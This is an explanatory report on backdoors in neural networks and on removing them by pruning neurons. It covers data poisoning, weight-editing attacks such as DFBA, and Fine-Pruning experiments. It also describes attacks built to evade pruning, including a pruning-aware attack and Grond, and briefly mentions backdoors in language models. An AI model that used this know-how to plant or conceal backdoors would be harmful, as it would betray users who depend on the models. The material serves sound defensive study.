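# Removing backdoors from neural networks by pruning neurons

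## What a backdoored network is and what the defender can see

A backdoor in a neural network is a hidden behaviour that an attacker plants in the model and that appears only when the input contains a particular pattern, called the trigger. On all other inputs, the network works as its user expects. Most of the research concerns image classifiers, which assign each picture one class from a fixed list. In these networks, the backdoor usually causes pictures containing the trigger to be assigned to a class the attacker has chosen, called the target class, regardless of what they show.

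Some defences search the training data for tampered pictures, and others test whether a given model has a backdoor. Pruning defences try to repair a trained network by finding the neurons that carry the backdoor and deleting or suppressing them, in the hope that the rest of the network still works. The main alternative to pruning is fine-tuning, which trains the existing model a little further on a small dataset.

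### How an attacker plants a backdoor

The standard example of a backdoored network is one that misreads a stop sign with a sticker on it. Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) trained such a network in *BadNets*, using 8,612 pictures of US road signs sorted into stop signs, speed-limit signs and warning signs. They copied some stop-sign pictures, added a yellow square about the size of a Post-it note to the sign in each copy, labelled the copies as speed-limit signs and trained the network on the originals and copies together. Training adjusts a network's weights to bring its answers closer to the labels, so the network learned to recognise ordinary stop signs but to classify those with a yellow square as speed-limit signs. It misclassified 90.3% of the stickered stop signs this way. When the researchers stuck a real Post-it note on a stop sign near their office and photographed it, the network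 classified it as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

An ordinary accuracy test would not have exposed the backdoor. On pictures without the sticker, the backdoored network averaged 89.3% accuracy, compared with 90.0% for a network trained without the backdoor. The gap was larger on genuine speed-limit signs, where accuracy fell from 88.3% to 82.9%, but a user without a clean version of the network has no baseline for comparison.

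According to *TED-LaST* (2025), attackers most commonly insert a backdoor by poisoning training data in this way, with a trigger added and the label changed. In *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017) attacked face-recognition networks trained on a dataset of around 600,000 pictures. About 50 poisoned pictures were enough to make the networks identify more than 90% of triggered inputs as the target person, even though the simulated attacker knew neither the network's design nor the rest of the training data.

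An attacker who runs the whole training process can change the training objective as well as poison the data, for instance so that triggered and clean pictures produce similar signals inside the network. Users often hand training to a cloud provider or download a network that somebody else has trained, and in both cases they see only the result. *Towards Backdoor Stealthiness in Model Parameter Space* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) classes these as supply-chain attacks, because the backdoored model reaches the user as a finished product.

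The attacker can also skip training and edit the weights of a finished network. Cao, Jia and colleagues (2024) did this without any training data in *Data Free Backdoor Attacks*. Their attack, DFBA, alters a single neuron in each layer before the last, along with some weights of the output layer. In their tests, the edited networks assigned every triggered input to the target class and lost less than 3% of their accuracy on clean inputs. They envision an attacker who downloads a popular network from a public model library, edits it and uploads it again.

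### The parts of a network that pruning acts on

A network consists of layers. Each neuron in a layer multiplies the outputs of the previous layer by a set of weights, adds them up together with a constant called the bias, and passes the sum through a simple function. The usual choice is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which outputs zero for a negative sum and leaves a positive sum as it is:

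output = max(0, *w* · *x* + *b*)

Here *x* is the previous layer's outputs, *w* is the weights and *b* is the bias. *Fine-Pruning* (Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2018) calls a neuron active on an input if its output is above zero and dormant if its output is zero. The last layer turns its sums into one probability per class, and the class with the highest probability is the network's answer.

Image classifiers are mostly convolutional networks. A convolutional layer slides a small block of weights, called a filter, across the whole picture and computes the same weighted sum at every position. The resulting grid of numbers, called a channel, shows where in the picture the filter's pattern occurs. In the small network that Gu and colleagues used for handwritten digits, the second convolutional layer has 32 filters of 400 weights each, and each filter produces a channel of 8 by 8 numbers. Strictly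 speaking, each of those 64 numbers is the output of a neuron, but in the pruning literature "neuron" has a different sense. Liu and colleagues use "pruning a neuron" in a convolutional layer to mean removing one output channel, and this report does the same from here on. Pruning sets the channel's weights or its output to zero, so that later layers receive nothing from it.

Many of these networks also contain batch normalisation, a step that usually sits between the filter and the ReLU and keeps each channel's values on a common scale. During training the network processes pictures in batches. For each channel, batch normalisation subtracts the mean of the values in the batch, divides by their standard deviation, multiplies the result by a learned scale and adds a learned shift:

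normalised value = scale × (value − mean) / standard deviation + shift

In practice, a tiny constant in the denominator prevents division by zero. A network in use may receive one picture at a time, with no batch to average over, so it uses running estimates of the mean and spread saved from training. Anyone who has the model can therefore read four numbers for each channel. The stored mean and spread summarise the training data, including any pictures the attacker poisoned.

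### What the defender has and lacks

*Countering Backdoor Attacks in Image Recognition* (Dunnett, Arablouei and colleagues, 2024) describes what most repair methods assume about the defender. She has the complete model, can inspect every weight, and has a small set of clean data, meaning correctly labelled images without the trigger. She has no images with the trigger and does not know what it looks like or which class is the target. She may not even know whether the network has a backdoor.

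The clean set is small because a defender with plenty of clean data could train her own network. Dunnett and colleagues tested repair methods with 2, 10 and 100 pictures per class. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small pictures with ten classes and 50,000 training pictures, that is 20, 200 and 1,000 pictures in total. Xu and colleagues gave most of the defences in their comparison 1% of the training data, or 500 pictures.

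The defender can run her clean pictures through the network and record how strongly each neuron responds, compare the weights of one neuron with those of its neighbours, switch neurons off one at a time and measure the effect on accuracy, or train the network further. She cannot check whether the repair worked, because that requires the trigger. Liu and colleagues note that a defender who prunes therefore cannot tell when she has removed enough neurons to disable the backdoor. Only a researcher who planted the backdoor can measure that, so every success rate in this literature comes from someone who knows more than the defender would.

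Liu and colleagues assume a strong attacker, who controls the training data and the training procedure and may even set weights by hand, but never sees the defender's held-out images. They reason that a defence should hold against a strong attacker, while research on attacks should assume a weak one to show that even a weak attacker is dangerous.

### Three measures of a repair

Researchers judge a repaired network by three percentages.

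- Clean accuracy is the share of trigger-free test inputs that the network classifies correctly. It shows what the repair cost.
- Attack success rate (ASR) is the share of triggered inputs that receive the target class. Dunnett and colleagues leave out pictures that belong to the target class anyway, since the right answer there would count as a success for the attacker.
- Recovery accuracy is the share of triggered inputs that receive their correct label after the defence.

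A pruned network can have a low attack success rate and still have a low recovery accuracy. Suppose a backdoored network classifies 95 of 100 stop signs with stickers on them as speed-limit signs. After pruning, it classifies only 3 as speed-limit signs, but it labels 40 of the others as stop signs and 57 as warning signs. The attack success rate has dropped from 95% to 3%, but recovery accuracy is only 40%, so a car that relied on this network would still miss most of these stop signs. The sticker now rarely produces the attacker's label, but it still disrupts recognition.

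High recovery accuracy does imply a low attack success rate. The network cannot give a triggered picture from outside the target class both its correct label and the target label, so the two rates add up to at most 100%. A recovery accuracy of 90%, for example, guarantees an attack success rate of 10% or less. Recovery accuracy is the stricter measure, and a study that leaves it out can make a repair look better than it is.

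Networks differ in how accurate they were before repair, and some comparisons correct for this. Dunnett and colleagues report an accuracy reduction ratio, which is the loss in clean accuracy divided by the accuracy before the repair, so a fall from 90% to 81% gives a ratio of 10%. They also normalise recovery accuracy, but not attack success rate. *Backdoor Mitigation via Invertible Pruning Masks* (2025) adopts the same measures, with a "recovery difference ratio" for which lower is better.

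Some attacks have no target class and aim only to cause any wrong answer, so their success needs a separate definition. For a road-sign attack of this type, Liu and colleagues define attack success as one minus the ratio of accuracy on triggered inputs to accuracy on clean ones.

### The attacks that serve as tests

A handful of attacks recur in almost every evaluation of pruning.

- BadNets, the attack of Gu and colleagues, puts a small patch in the picture, such as a white square of 3 by 3 pixels in one corner. The patch is the same every time.
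- Blended, from Chen and colleagues, mixes one fixed image faintly into the whole picture. Their examples were a Hello Kitty cartoon and a pattern of random pixels.
- SSBA, short for sample-specific backdoor attack, adds invisible noise that differs from picture to picture. Li, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Invisible Backdoor Attack with Sample-Specific Triggers*, introduced it, and it needs access to the training data only.
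- WaNet bends the picture very slightly. *WaNet* (2021) describes the distortion as small and smooth enough to escape notice.
- The input-aware attack, which some papers abbreviate as IAB and others as IAD, generates a separate visible pattern for each picture, and the pattern made for one picture does not work on another.
- Narcissus adds a faint disturbance to training pictures and leaves their labels alone.
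- Adap-Blend also blends an image into the picture, but aims to make triggered and clean pictures hard to tell apart by the signals they produce inside the network.
- DFBA is the weight-editing attack of Cao and colleagues, with one fixed patch as its trigger.

The triggers of BadNets, Blended and DFBA are fixed, while those of SSBA and the input-aware attack vary with the input. Dunnett and colleagues also put WaNet in the varying group, which makes sense because the same bend changes different pixels in different pictures. They say attackers moved towards varying triggers because early defences succeeded at reconstructing fixed ones. Attackers often need more control to use varying triggers. In Dunnett and colleagues' classification, WaNet and the input-aware attack require control of training, whereas BadNets, Blended and SSBA require only poisoned data.

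BadNets, Blended and SSBA relabel their poisoned pictures as the target class, so a person who looks through the training set may notice a stop sign labeled as a speed limit sign. Narcissus avoids that risk because every picture it alters keeps its true label. Adap-Blend leaves some of its triggered pictures correctly labeled, according to Xu and colleagues. DFBA uses no training data, so there are no poisoned labels to find.

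### Pruning before backdoors

Engineers pruned networks to save computation long before anyone worried about backdoors. Every neuron adds arithmetic each time the network runs, and trained networks tend to contain many neurons that contribute little to the output. Liu and colleagues cite several earlier studies in which a significant fraction of the neurons could be removed without loss of accuracy. In their own networks for recognising faces, spoken digits and road signs, accuracy on clean inputs stayed close to the original after they removed between 68% and 82% of the neurons in the last convolutional layer, depending on the network.

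This slack lets a defender remove neurons on suspicion, with little harm if she is wrong. It also helps explain how a backdoor fits into a network. Liu and colleagues argue that a network must have had spare capacity if it can learn to misbehave on triggered inputs while still performing well on clean ones. They found neurons that respond to the trigger but are inactive on clean data.

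## The assumption that a backdoor sits in a few separable neurons

Pruning can only repair a network if the backdoor occupies neurons that a defender can delete without seriously harming the network's other functions. This idea goes back to the first work on backdoors, where Gu and colleagues began by imagining an attacker who runs two networks side by side. One network classifies the image and the other detects the trigger. A final layer outputs the attacker's class whenever the detector fires. A defender could remove such a backdoor by disconnecting the detector.

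The user usually fixes the architecture in advance, so the attacker cannot add a separate detector for the trigger. Training has to fit the detector into the same layers that classify the image, and ordinary training doesn't force the two tasks to use different neurons. Dunnett and colleagues trace pruning defences to the hypothesis that some components serve the main task and others serve the backdoor.

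### Four claims in one

The assumption combines four claims, any of which can be false while the others hold.

- **Few neurons carry the backdoor.** If hundreds of neurons each contribute a little, none of them stands out, and the defender may have to delete a large part of the network to disable the trigger.
- **They are distinct from the neurons the main task needs.** If the same neuron responds to the trigger and helps to recognise stop signs, deleting it damages the recognition of stop signs too.
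- **A defender can recognise them without the trigger.** If she cannot, she deletes the wrong neurons and the backdoor survives, even though it was removable in principle.
- **The network works without them.** The remaining neurons must still classify clean images, and they must also give triggered images their correct labels. Otherwise the repair ends with a low attack success rate and a low recovery accuracy.

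Neurons that the main task can do without are easily confused with neurons that it doesn't use. A neuron may take part in the main task and still be dispensable because other neurons do the same job. A defender may also delete neurons that the main task never used and find that the trigger still disturbs recognition through the neurons that remain.

Zheng, Tang and colleagues (2022), in *Pre-activation Distributions Expose Backdoor Neurons*, turned part of the assumption into a formal definition. They run triggered images through the network and compute the cross-entropy loss against the correct labels. This loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to the correct label, so it is high while the backdoor works. They then prune a single neuron and compute the loss again:

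sensitivity of a neuron = loss with the neuron − loss without it

A neuron counts as a backdoor neuron if its sensitivity exceeds a chosen threshold. Zheng and colleagues assume that every backdoored network has at least one, and they call this a prerequisite for all pruning defences. They also assume that backdoor neurons are far fewer than the channels in a layer. But the definition does not use clean images, so a neuron can qualify even if removing it severely damages performance on the main task.

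### A toy network with three neurons

A very small example shows how much depends on whether the backdoor has a neuron to itself. Suppose a network sorts images into classes A and B, and its last hidden layer has three neurons with outputs *h*1, *h*2 and *h*3. The output layer computes one sum per class, called a logit, and the class with the higher logit is the answer:

logit A = *h*1

logit B = *h*2 + 3 · *h*3

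A clean class-A image gives *h* = (2.5, 0.5, 0), so the logits are 2.5 for A and 0.5 for B. A clean class-B image gives *h* = (0.5, 2, 0), so the logits are 0.5 for A and 2 for B. The network classifies both images correctly.

Suppose an attacker plants a backdoor with B as the target class. The trigger sets *h*3 to 1 in network 1 and raises *h*2 to 4 in network 2, and changes nothing else in either network. The table gives the logits for A and B, in that order, and the resulting answer.

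| Image | Network 1 | Network 1 without *h*3 | Network 2 | Network 2 without *h*2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean A | 2.5, 0.5: A | 2.5, 0.5: A | 2.5, 0.5: A | 2.5, 0: A |
| Clean B | 0.5, 2: B | 0.5, 2: B | 0.5, 2: B | 0.5, 0: **A** |
| A with trigger | 2.5, 3.5: **B** | 2.5, 0.5: A | 2.5, 4: **B** | 2.5, 0: A |

Pruning *h*3 disables the backdoor in network 1. The triggered image gets its correct label back, and the logits of the clean images do not change. Pruning *h*2 in network 2 also disables the backdoor, but the network then assigns every image to class A because *h*2 was its only evidence for class B. If half of the test images belong to class B, clean accuracy drops from 100% to 50%.

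The sensitivity score does not show this difference. For the triggered class-A image, pruning *h*3 in network 1 lowers the loss from 1.31 to 0.13, a sensitivity of 1.19. Pruning *h*2 in network 2 lowers it from 1.70 to 0.08, a sensitivity of 1.62. The score therefore marks *h*2 as the clearer backdoor neuron, even though it cannot be removed without harming network 2.

A defender who examines this layer with clean images also cannot tell the two networks apart, because the outputs of the three neurons and the weights of the output layer are identical. The networks differ only in how their earlier layers respond to the trigger, which she does not have. If she prunes *h*3 because it stays at zero on clean images, she repairs network 1. In network 2, she removes only an idle neuron. The network still assigns the triggered image to class B, by 4 to 2.5, and she cannot tell from its accuracy on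 clean images that the backdoor remains.

In network 2, the defender can halve *h*2 instead of deleting it. The triggered image then gets logits of 2.5 for class A and 2 for class B, so it returns to class A. The clean class-B image gets 0.5 and 1, so it stays in class B, but the lead of class B shrinks from 1.5 to 0.5 and noisier images might now be misclassified. Weakening a neuron can therefore remove a backdoor that shares it with the main task, even when deleting the neuron would damage that task.

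The backdoor in network 1 can be spread over many neurons by replacing *h*3 with thirty neurons that each add 0.1 to logit B when the trigger is present. The triggered image still gets 3.5 for B, but deleting any one of the thirty lowers that only to 3.4. The defender has to find and delete at least eleven of them before class A wins.

### Trigger-activated change

Researchers who know the trigger can measure directly how strongly each neuron responds to it. The standard measure is the trigger-activated change, or TAC, which Zheng, Tang and colleagues (2022), in *Data-free Backdoor Removal based on Channel Lipschitzness*, introduced. They run the same images through the network with and without the trigger and average the difference in each neuron's output:

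TAC of neuron *k* = (1/*N*) · Σ ‖ *F*ₖ(*x*) − *F*ₖ(δ(*x*)) ‖

Here *F*ₖ(*x*) is the output of neuron *k* on the clean image *x*, δ(*x*) is the same image with the trigger added, and the sum runs over *N* images. In a convolutional layer, the output is a grid of numbers, and the double bars mean squaring the difference at every position, adding up the squares and taking the square root. If the output is a single number, they give the size of the difference.

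In the toy example, averaging over one class-A image and one class-B image gives these values:

| | TAC of *h*2 | TAC of *h*3 |
|---|---|---|
| Network 1 | (0 + 0) / 2 = 0 | (1 + 1) / 2 = 1 |
| Network 2 | (3.5 + 2) / 2 = 2.75 | (0 + 0) / 2 = 0 |

TAC identifies the right neuron in both networks, which a defender with only clean images could not do. But it does not measure whether the network can work without that neuron. The highest value in the table is 2.75, for *h*2, and removing *h*2 destroys the network's accuracy on class B.

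TAC also doesn't measure what later layers do with a neuron's output. In network 1, an increase of only 1 in *h*3 adds 3 to logit B, because the output layer multiplies *h*3 by 3. A neuron with a large TAC may have little effect on the logits if later layers give it a small weight.

Papers differ slightly in how they define the change a trigger causes in a neuron's activation. Zheng and colleagues take the norm of the change, so rises and falls count alike. Iwahana, Yamasaki and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Backdoor Removal by Reconstructing Trigger-Activated Changes in Latent Representation*, keep the sign and average over images, so a rise on one image can cancel a fall on another. They justify averaging by observing that the same trigger tends to activate similar neurons whatever the image shows. This is less certain for attacks that give every image its own trigger, and an average could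 hide neurons that respond strongly to only some of the triggers.

Zheng and colleagues stress that TAC is a tool for studying backdoors and not a defence, since it requires the trigger.

### Neurons that respond only to the trigger

The earliest evidence for separate backdoor neurons comes from Gu and colleagues, who attacked a handwritten-digit network and then displayed its 16 first-layer filters as images. Some filters appeared to be dedicated to the trigger, which was either one bright pixel or a small pattern of bright pixels in the bottom right corner. This was an easy case because the trigger never overlapped with part of a digit. The researchers had checked that the corner was dark in every clean image.

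In the road-sign networks, they found no such filters. They suggest this is partly because the signs and the sticker appear at many sizes and angles. The network may therefore build its trigger detector over several layers, combining edges and patches of colour into more complex shapes, as it does to detect ordinary objects.

The result was clearer in the last convolutional layer of a road-sign network. Gu and colleagues averaged each neuron's output over clean images and over triggered images, then subtracted one average from the other. Three groups of neurons were active only when the trigger was present, and the trigger did not affect the other neurons. This matches network 1 in the toy example, where *h*3 stays at zero until the trigger appears.

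Gu and colleagues also tested whether these neurons cause the misbehaviour or merely accompany it. They retrained the upper layers of the network to classify Swedish road signs and left the convolutional layers unchanged. The retrained network classified 61.6% of triggered Swedish signs correctly. When they amplified the three groups of neurons a hundredfold, this figure dropped to 30.8%, so the neurons contribute to the backdoor. But accuracy on clean Swedish signs also dropped, from 74.9% to 59.4%, which suggests that the separation was not perfect on the new task.

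In 2018, Liu and colleagues replicated the finding of dormant neurons in networks for two other kinds of input. The first network recognised faces and had learned to identify anyone wearing a particular pair of sunglasses as a chosen person. The second recognised spoken digits and had learned to output the next digit when the recording contained a certain noise. In the last convolutional layer of the face network, a set of neurons was dormant on clean faces and active on faces with the sunglasses, judging by their average outputs.

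These experiments support the claims that few neurons carry the backdoor and that they are distinct from those used for the main task. They also suggest that a defender without the trigger can look for backdoor neurons by checking which neurons are inactive on clean data. Liu and colleagues based their defence, Fine-Pruning, on this idea. Inactivity on clean data doesn't reliably identify backdoor neurons, though, because some of the inactive neurons they pruned didn't respond to triggered inputs either.

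The evidence is also narrow. It covers the final convolutional layer of a few networks, and the triggers (a sticker, a pair of sunglasses and a fixed noise) were conspicuous and much the same in every input. Backdoors don't have to use neurons that are dormant on clean inputs. In the same paper, Liu and colleagues built an attack in which clean and triggered inputs activate the same neurons.

### Pruning with knowledge of the trigger

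A more direct test is to delete the neurons that respond most to the trigger and see whether the network still works. Xu and colleagues did this in 2025 for ten attacks, most of which used triggers much less conspicuous than a sticker.

They first computed the TAC of 512 neurons in networks with various backdoors and in networks without one. The clean networks served as a baseline, because any trigger changes the input and a neuron may respond to that change even in a network with no backdoor. The values were substantially higher in the backdoored networks, where some neurons had far higher values than the rest. This was true even for attacks designed to make the trigger invisible or to make triggered and clean images produce similar signals inside the network.

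The researchers then zeroed the weights of every neuron whose TAC exceeded a threshold, and measured clean accuracy and attack success rate at a range of thresholds. For each of the ten attacks, at least one threshold gave high clean accuracy and a low attack success rate.

This is the best evidence that pruning can work in principle. In these ten networks, a limited set of neurons carried the backdoor, and the networks could perform the main task without them. The result is more convincing than the observation of dormant neurons because it comes from deleting neurons, and it does not require the backdoor neurons to be inactive on clean images.

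Xu and colleagues used the trigger twice, first to rank the neurons and then to see which threshold disabled the backdoor. A defender does not have the trigger and can do neither, so the experiment is not evidence that a defender could have achieved the same result. It leaves open whether anyone can recognise the neurons without the trigger, and how many triggered images the network again classified correctly.

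For the same reason, a defence's failure against one of these attacks does not show that the backdoor was inseparable. The defence may have deleted the wrong neurons, or targeted the right ones but used the wrong pruning threshold.

### Evidence against a clean split

If a network consisted of a clean part and a backdoor part, TAC values should fall into two groups, one near zero and one far above it, but the original measurements do not. Zheng and colleagues plotted TAC for each layer of a ResNet-18, a widely used convolutional network, after a BadNets attack on CIFAR-10. They highlighted a few channels in some layers with extremely high values as the likely backdoor channels. Dunnett and colleagues examined the same plots and noted that most channels have a TAC above zero and that the channels do not form two distinct clusters. They concluded that pruning may not be the most effective strategy.

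There are a few extreme values, followed by a gradual decline with no obvious place to set a threshold. A high threshold leaves many neurons that respond to the trigger, while a low one deletes neurons that the main task may need.

Pruning can still work without such a gap, because a neuron can respond to the trigger without having much influence on the final answer, and a defender does not have to remove every trace of the trigger's effect. In the toy example with thirty backdoor neurons, deleting eleven was enough to restore the correct answer, although the other nineteen still responded. The ten successful repairs by Xu and colleagues likewise show that a usable threshold can exist even if most neurons respond a little. But without a gap, no simple rule can sort every neuron into one of two kinds.

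A backdoor can also lack prominent neurons. Xu and colleagues designed an attack, Grond, that spreads the backdoor across many neurons, and its sorted TAC values show few outliers. Pruning the neurons with the highest TAC lowered clean accuracy, which indicates that even someone who knew the trigger could not easily separate the backdoor from the main task. This is a stronger negative result than the failure of a practical defence, which might fail only because the defender doesn't know the trigger. However, Grond's attacker controls the whole training process, so the result shows that such backdoors are possible, not that they arise by themselves.

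Poisoning without false labels may produce shared neurons as a side effect. *Temporal Poisoning* (2026) studies such an attack on spiking networks, whose neurons communicate in brief pulses. Pruning the least active neurons did not remove the backdoor within the permitted loss of clean accuracy. The paper's explanation is that the network learns the trigger with neurons that clean images already use, which leaves no dormant neurons to prune. This is plausible, but the pruning result alone cannot confirm it, because pruning by activity would also fail if the backdoor had its own neurons and they happened to be active on clean images.

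Some newer defences no longer assume a strict division between clean and backdoor neurons. *Backdoor Mitigation via Invertible Pruning Masks* treats most components as a backbone that both tasks share and considers only a selected subset for pruning. One reason is that if every neuron belonged to exactly one task, the clean and backdoor parts would each need enough neurons in every layer to carry a signal from input to output. That is hard to reconcile with the idea that the backdoor occupies only a few neurons.

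Results from language models are also mixed. *SafeSeek* (2026) disabled one backdoor by removing a very sparse circuit, but *ToxScreen* (2026) found that another was distributed at least as widely as the model's general abilities.

The least supported claim is that a defender can identify which neurons to prune without having the trigger. Iwahana and colleagues found that the neurons existing defences select often match poorly with those that have the highest TAC, and they blame this mismatch for many failed repairs.

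Iwahana and colleagues also show that the trigger's effect can be estimated to some extent from clean images. For each class, they calculate the smallest shift in the last hidden layer that would push all the clean images into that class. The target class tends to need an unusually small shift because training with the backdoor has moved its boundary closer to the clean images. In a backdoored ResNet-18, this shift correlated strongly with the layer's true TAC values, so a defender can learn something about which neurons the trigger affects, at least in that layer. However, when they used the estimate both to prune and to fine-tune, fine-tuning gave the better repair.

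## Pruning neurons that stay silent on clean data

In 2017, Gu and colleagues suggested that a user could look for sections of a network that never activate during validation and inspect their behaviour. A year later, Liu and colleagues proposed deleting such neurons. They first tested pruning by itself, then built an attack that defeats it, and then combined pruning with fine-tuning in a defence called Fine-Pruning.

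### How the defender prunes

The pruning part has four steps.

1. Run the clean validation images through the network and record the average output of each neuron in the last convolutional layer.
2. Rank the neurons from the lowest average to the highest.
3. Prune the neuron with the lowest average and measure the network's accuracy on the validation images.
4. Continue up the ranking, one neuron at a time, and stop when accuracy falls below a limit chosen in advance.

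A ReLU never outputs a negative number, so its outputs on different images cannot cancel. If a neuron's average output over the clean images is zero, the neuron was dormant on every one of them.

Liu and colleagues pruned only the last convolutional layer. They reasoned that later layers encode features sparsely, with few neurons per feature, so deleting a neuron there changes the network's behaviour more. The procedure takes little compute because the defender only has to run the network on her validation images, with no training.

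In the experiments in "Fine-Pruning", pruning went through roughly three phases. The first neurons pruned respond to neither clean nor triggered inputs, so removing them affects neither clean accuracy nor the attack success rate. The next ones respond to the trigger but not to clean inputs, so the attack success rate falls while clean accuracy holds. Finally, pruning reaches neurons that clean inputs activate, and the defender stops when clean accuracy drops.

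The defender can observe only the last of these changes, because the accuracy she measures stays flat through the first two phases. She therefore has to keep pruning until accuracy drops.

If idle neurons and backdoor neurons both output exactly zero on clean images, they tie in the ranking, so the ranking alone does not determine which are pruned first. Pruning had no effect at first, which suggests that the backdoor neurons responded faintly to clean images and so were pruned after the idle ones, but the experiments did not test this.

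### Results on faces, speech and road signs

Liu and colleagues tried the procedure on three backdoored networks.

- The face network, a design called DeepID, learned to recognise 1,283 people. The researchers had 100 pictures of each person, trained the network on 90% of the pictures and kept the rest for testing. The attack added the trigger sunglasses to the faces of 180 people. The network classified 97.8% of clean pictures correctly and identified every face with the sunglasses as the target person.
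- The speech network was AlexNet, originally an image classifier, trained on 3,000 clean recordings of spoken digits and 300 poisoned ones. Its clean accuracy was 99% and the attack success rate was 77%.
- The road-sign network, Faster R-CNN, locates signs in a photograph and then classifies them. It trained on 6,889 pictures and a poisoned copy of each. Clean accuracy was 85%, and a Post-it note on a sign caused a wrong answer of any kind with a success rate of 99%.

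In all three networks, the attack success rate dropped sharply after pruning had removed 68% to 82% of the layer, depending on the network, while clean accuracy was still close to its original level. AlexNet's last convolutional layer has 256 channels, so pruning in this range would remove between 174 and 210 of them.

For a real defender, the attack's success rate when she stops pruning is more relevant. The researchers stopped once clean accuracy had fallen by more than 4%. By then, attack success had dropped from 99% to 0% for faces, from 77% to 13% for speech and from 98% to 35% for road signs.

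The road-sign success rate is not comparable with the other two because that attack has no target class. Its rate is the proportional drop in accuracy from clean signs to triggered ones. A rate of 35% means that the pruned network was 65% as accurate on signs with a Post-it note as on signs without one. If its clean accuracy was about 81% after pruning, it classified about 53% of the triggered signs correctly. For faces and speech, the study does not report how accurately the pruned networks classified triggered inputs.

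### A backdoor that shares its neurons with the main task

The procedure depends on the backdoor using neurons that are dormant on clean inputs. Liu and colleagues built a counterexample, the pruning-aware attack, in which clean and triggered inputs activate the same neurons. In the face network, about 84% of the neurons in the last convolutional layer were dormant on both kinds of input. In the speech and road-sign networks, only 3% to 15% of the layer's neurons were active.

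Without a defence, networks with these backdoors had similar clean accuracy to networks with ordinary ones. Attack success was also nearly the same for faces and speech, but for road signs it was 90% instead of 99%.

Pruning was much less effective because the ranking now contained idle neurons followed by neurons that both tasks used. The middle phase, in which pruning removes the backdoor without reducing accuracy, was missing.

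- For faces, clean accuracy fell first. By the time attack success dropped, the network classified fewer than 23% of clean faces correctly.
- For speech, both rates fell gradually. Reducing attack success to 13% had cost 4% of clean accuracy with the ordinary backdoor, but it cost 55% with this one.
- For road signs, clean accuracy fell while attack success stayed high.

A backdoor can work without dormant neurons in two ways. A ReLU output has no upper limit, so the trigger can push a neuron's output higher than clean inputs do, as in network 2 of the toy example. The trigger can also suppress neurons that clean inputs normally activate. In both cases, a neuron's average output on clean images doesn't help identify whether it carries the backdoor.

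This result is consistent with the earlier observations of dormant backdoor neurons. Those networks came from ordinary training on poisoned data, whereas the counterexample assumes an attacker who controls the training procedure and expects the defender to prune. Dormancy is therefore a common side effect of planting a backdoor, but an attacker can avoid it.

### Why fine-tuning leaves dormant neurons alone

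A defender who has the resources for some training can also fine-tune the network on clean data, which is much faster than training a new network. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned AlexNet in less than an hour, while training it from scratch can take more than six days.

But fine-tuning has a weakness that follows from how training updates weights. Each step changes a weight in proportion to its gradient, which is the rate at which the loss changes when the weight changes. For a neuron with output *h* = max(0, *w* · *x* + *b*), the chain rule gives

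gradient for *w* = (∂loss/∂*h*) · *g* · *x*

where *g* is 1 if the sum *w* · *x* + *b* is positive and 0 if it is negative.

Suppose a ReLU neuron's weighted input sum is −0.4 on a clean image. A slight change in one incoming weight might move the sum to −0.39, but the output is still zero, so the loss stays the same and the gradient for that weight is zero. If this happens on every clean image, fine-tuning never changes the neuron's incoming weights. It doesn't change the outgoing weights either, because their gradients are proportional to the neuron's output, which is also zero. A backdoor neuron that is dormant on clean data therefore keeps its weights through fine-tuning and can still respond to the trigger.

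Clean images produce no gradients for a neuron only if it is completely dormant on them. A neuron with a low average activation may still respond to a few clean images, and those images produce gradients. Fine-tuning can also change earlier layers, which alters the input a dormant neuron receives when the trigger is present, so the backdoor can weaken even if the neuron's own weights stay fixed.

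Later measurements suggest a second reason for small gradients. In *Enhancing Fine-Tuning Based Backdoor Defense with Sharpness-Aware Minimization*, Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned a network with a Blended backdoor for 100 passes (epochs) through 5% of the clean training data. The attack success rate fell only from 97.71% to 82.22%. They measured the gradients of the 512 neurons in the last convolutional layer during the first batch and sorted the neurons by trigger-activated change. All the gradients were very small, and those of neurons that responded strongly to the trigger were not clearly different from the rest.

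If dormancy were the main cause, the backdoor neurons should have had smaller gradients than the others. Zhu and colleagues suggest instead that the network already fits the clean data too well for fine-tuning to change it much. This good fit makes the first factor in the formula above small for every neuron. With the usual cross-entropy loss, the gradient for the correct class's logit is the predicted probability minus one. This gradient is −0.4 if the network gives the correct class a probability of 0.6, and −0.01 if the probability is 0.99.

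*BackdoorBench* (2024), a benchmark of attacks and defences, supports this explanation. In one comparison, a network trained on 5% poisoned data classified 99% of the fine-tuning images correctly before fine-tuning, which then changed its neurons' outputs little. A network trained on 10% poisoned data initially classified 92% of those images correctly, and fine-tuning changed its neurons' outputs much more and weakened the backdoor considerably. Fine-tuning can therefore fail even against backdoor neurons that are active on clean data.

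### Pruning first, then fine-tuning

Fine-Pruning first prunes the network as described above, then fine-tunes the pruned network on clean data. Liu and colleagues argue that each step compensates for the other's weakness.

If the backdoor uses dormant neurons, pruning removes them, and fine-tuning then recovers some or all of the lost accuracy. If the backdoor shares neurons with the main task, pruning leaves those neurons in place because they are not dormant. But clean inputs activate them and give them nonzero gradients, so fine-tuning can change them.

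The table gives clean accuracy followed by attack success rate, both in percent.

| Network and attack | No defence | Fine-tuning | Fine-Pruning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faces, ordinary | 97.8 / 100.0 | 97.8 / 0.0 | 97.8 / 0.0 |
| Faces, pruning-aware | 97.4 / 99.8 | 97.8 / 0.0 | 97.7 / 0.0 |
| Speech, ordinary | 99.0 / 77.0 | 99.0 / 43.5 | 98.8 / 2.0 |
| Speech, pruning-aware | 98.8 / 78.0 | 98.8 / 52.0 | 98.6 / 0.0 |
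| Road signs, ordinary | 84.9 / 99.1 | 85.7 / 92.1 | 87.3 / 28.8 |
| Road signs, pruning-aware | 82.0 / 89.9 | 87.2 / 41.9 | 87.4 / 36.6 |

Fine-Pruning reduced attack success to 2% or less in all four face and speech experiments and never lowered clean accuracy by more than 0.2 points. It raised clean accuracy on road signs.

The evidence for combining pruning with fine-tuning comes mostly from the ordinary speech and road-sign backdoors, which still had success rates of 43.5% and 92.1% after fine-tuning alone. The face experiments don't support combining them, because fine-tuning alone removed both face backdoors. According to the gradient argument, the ordinary face backdoor should have survived, because its neurons were dormant on clean faces, judging by their average outputs.

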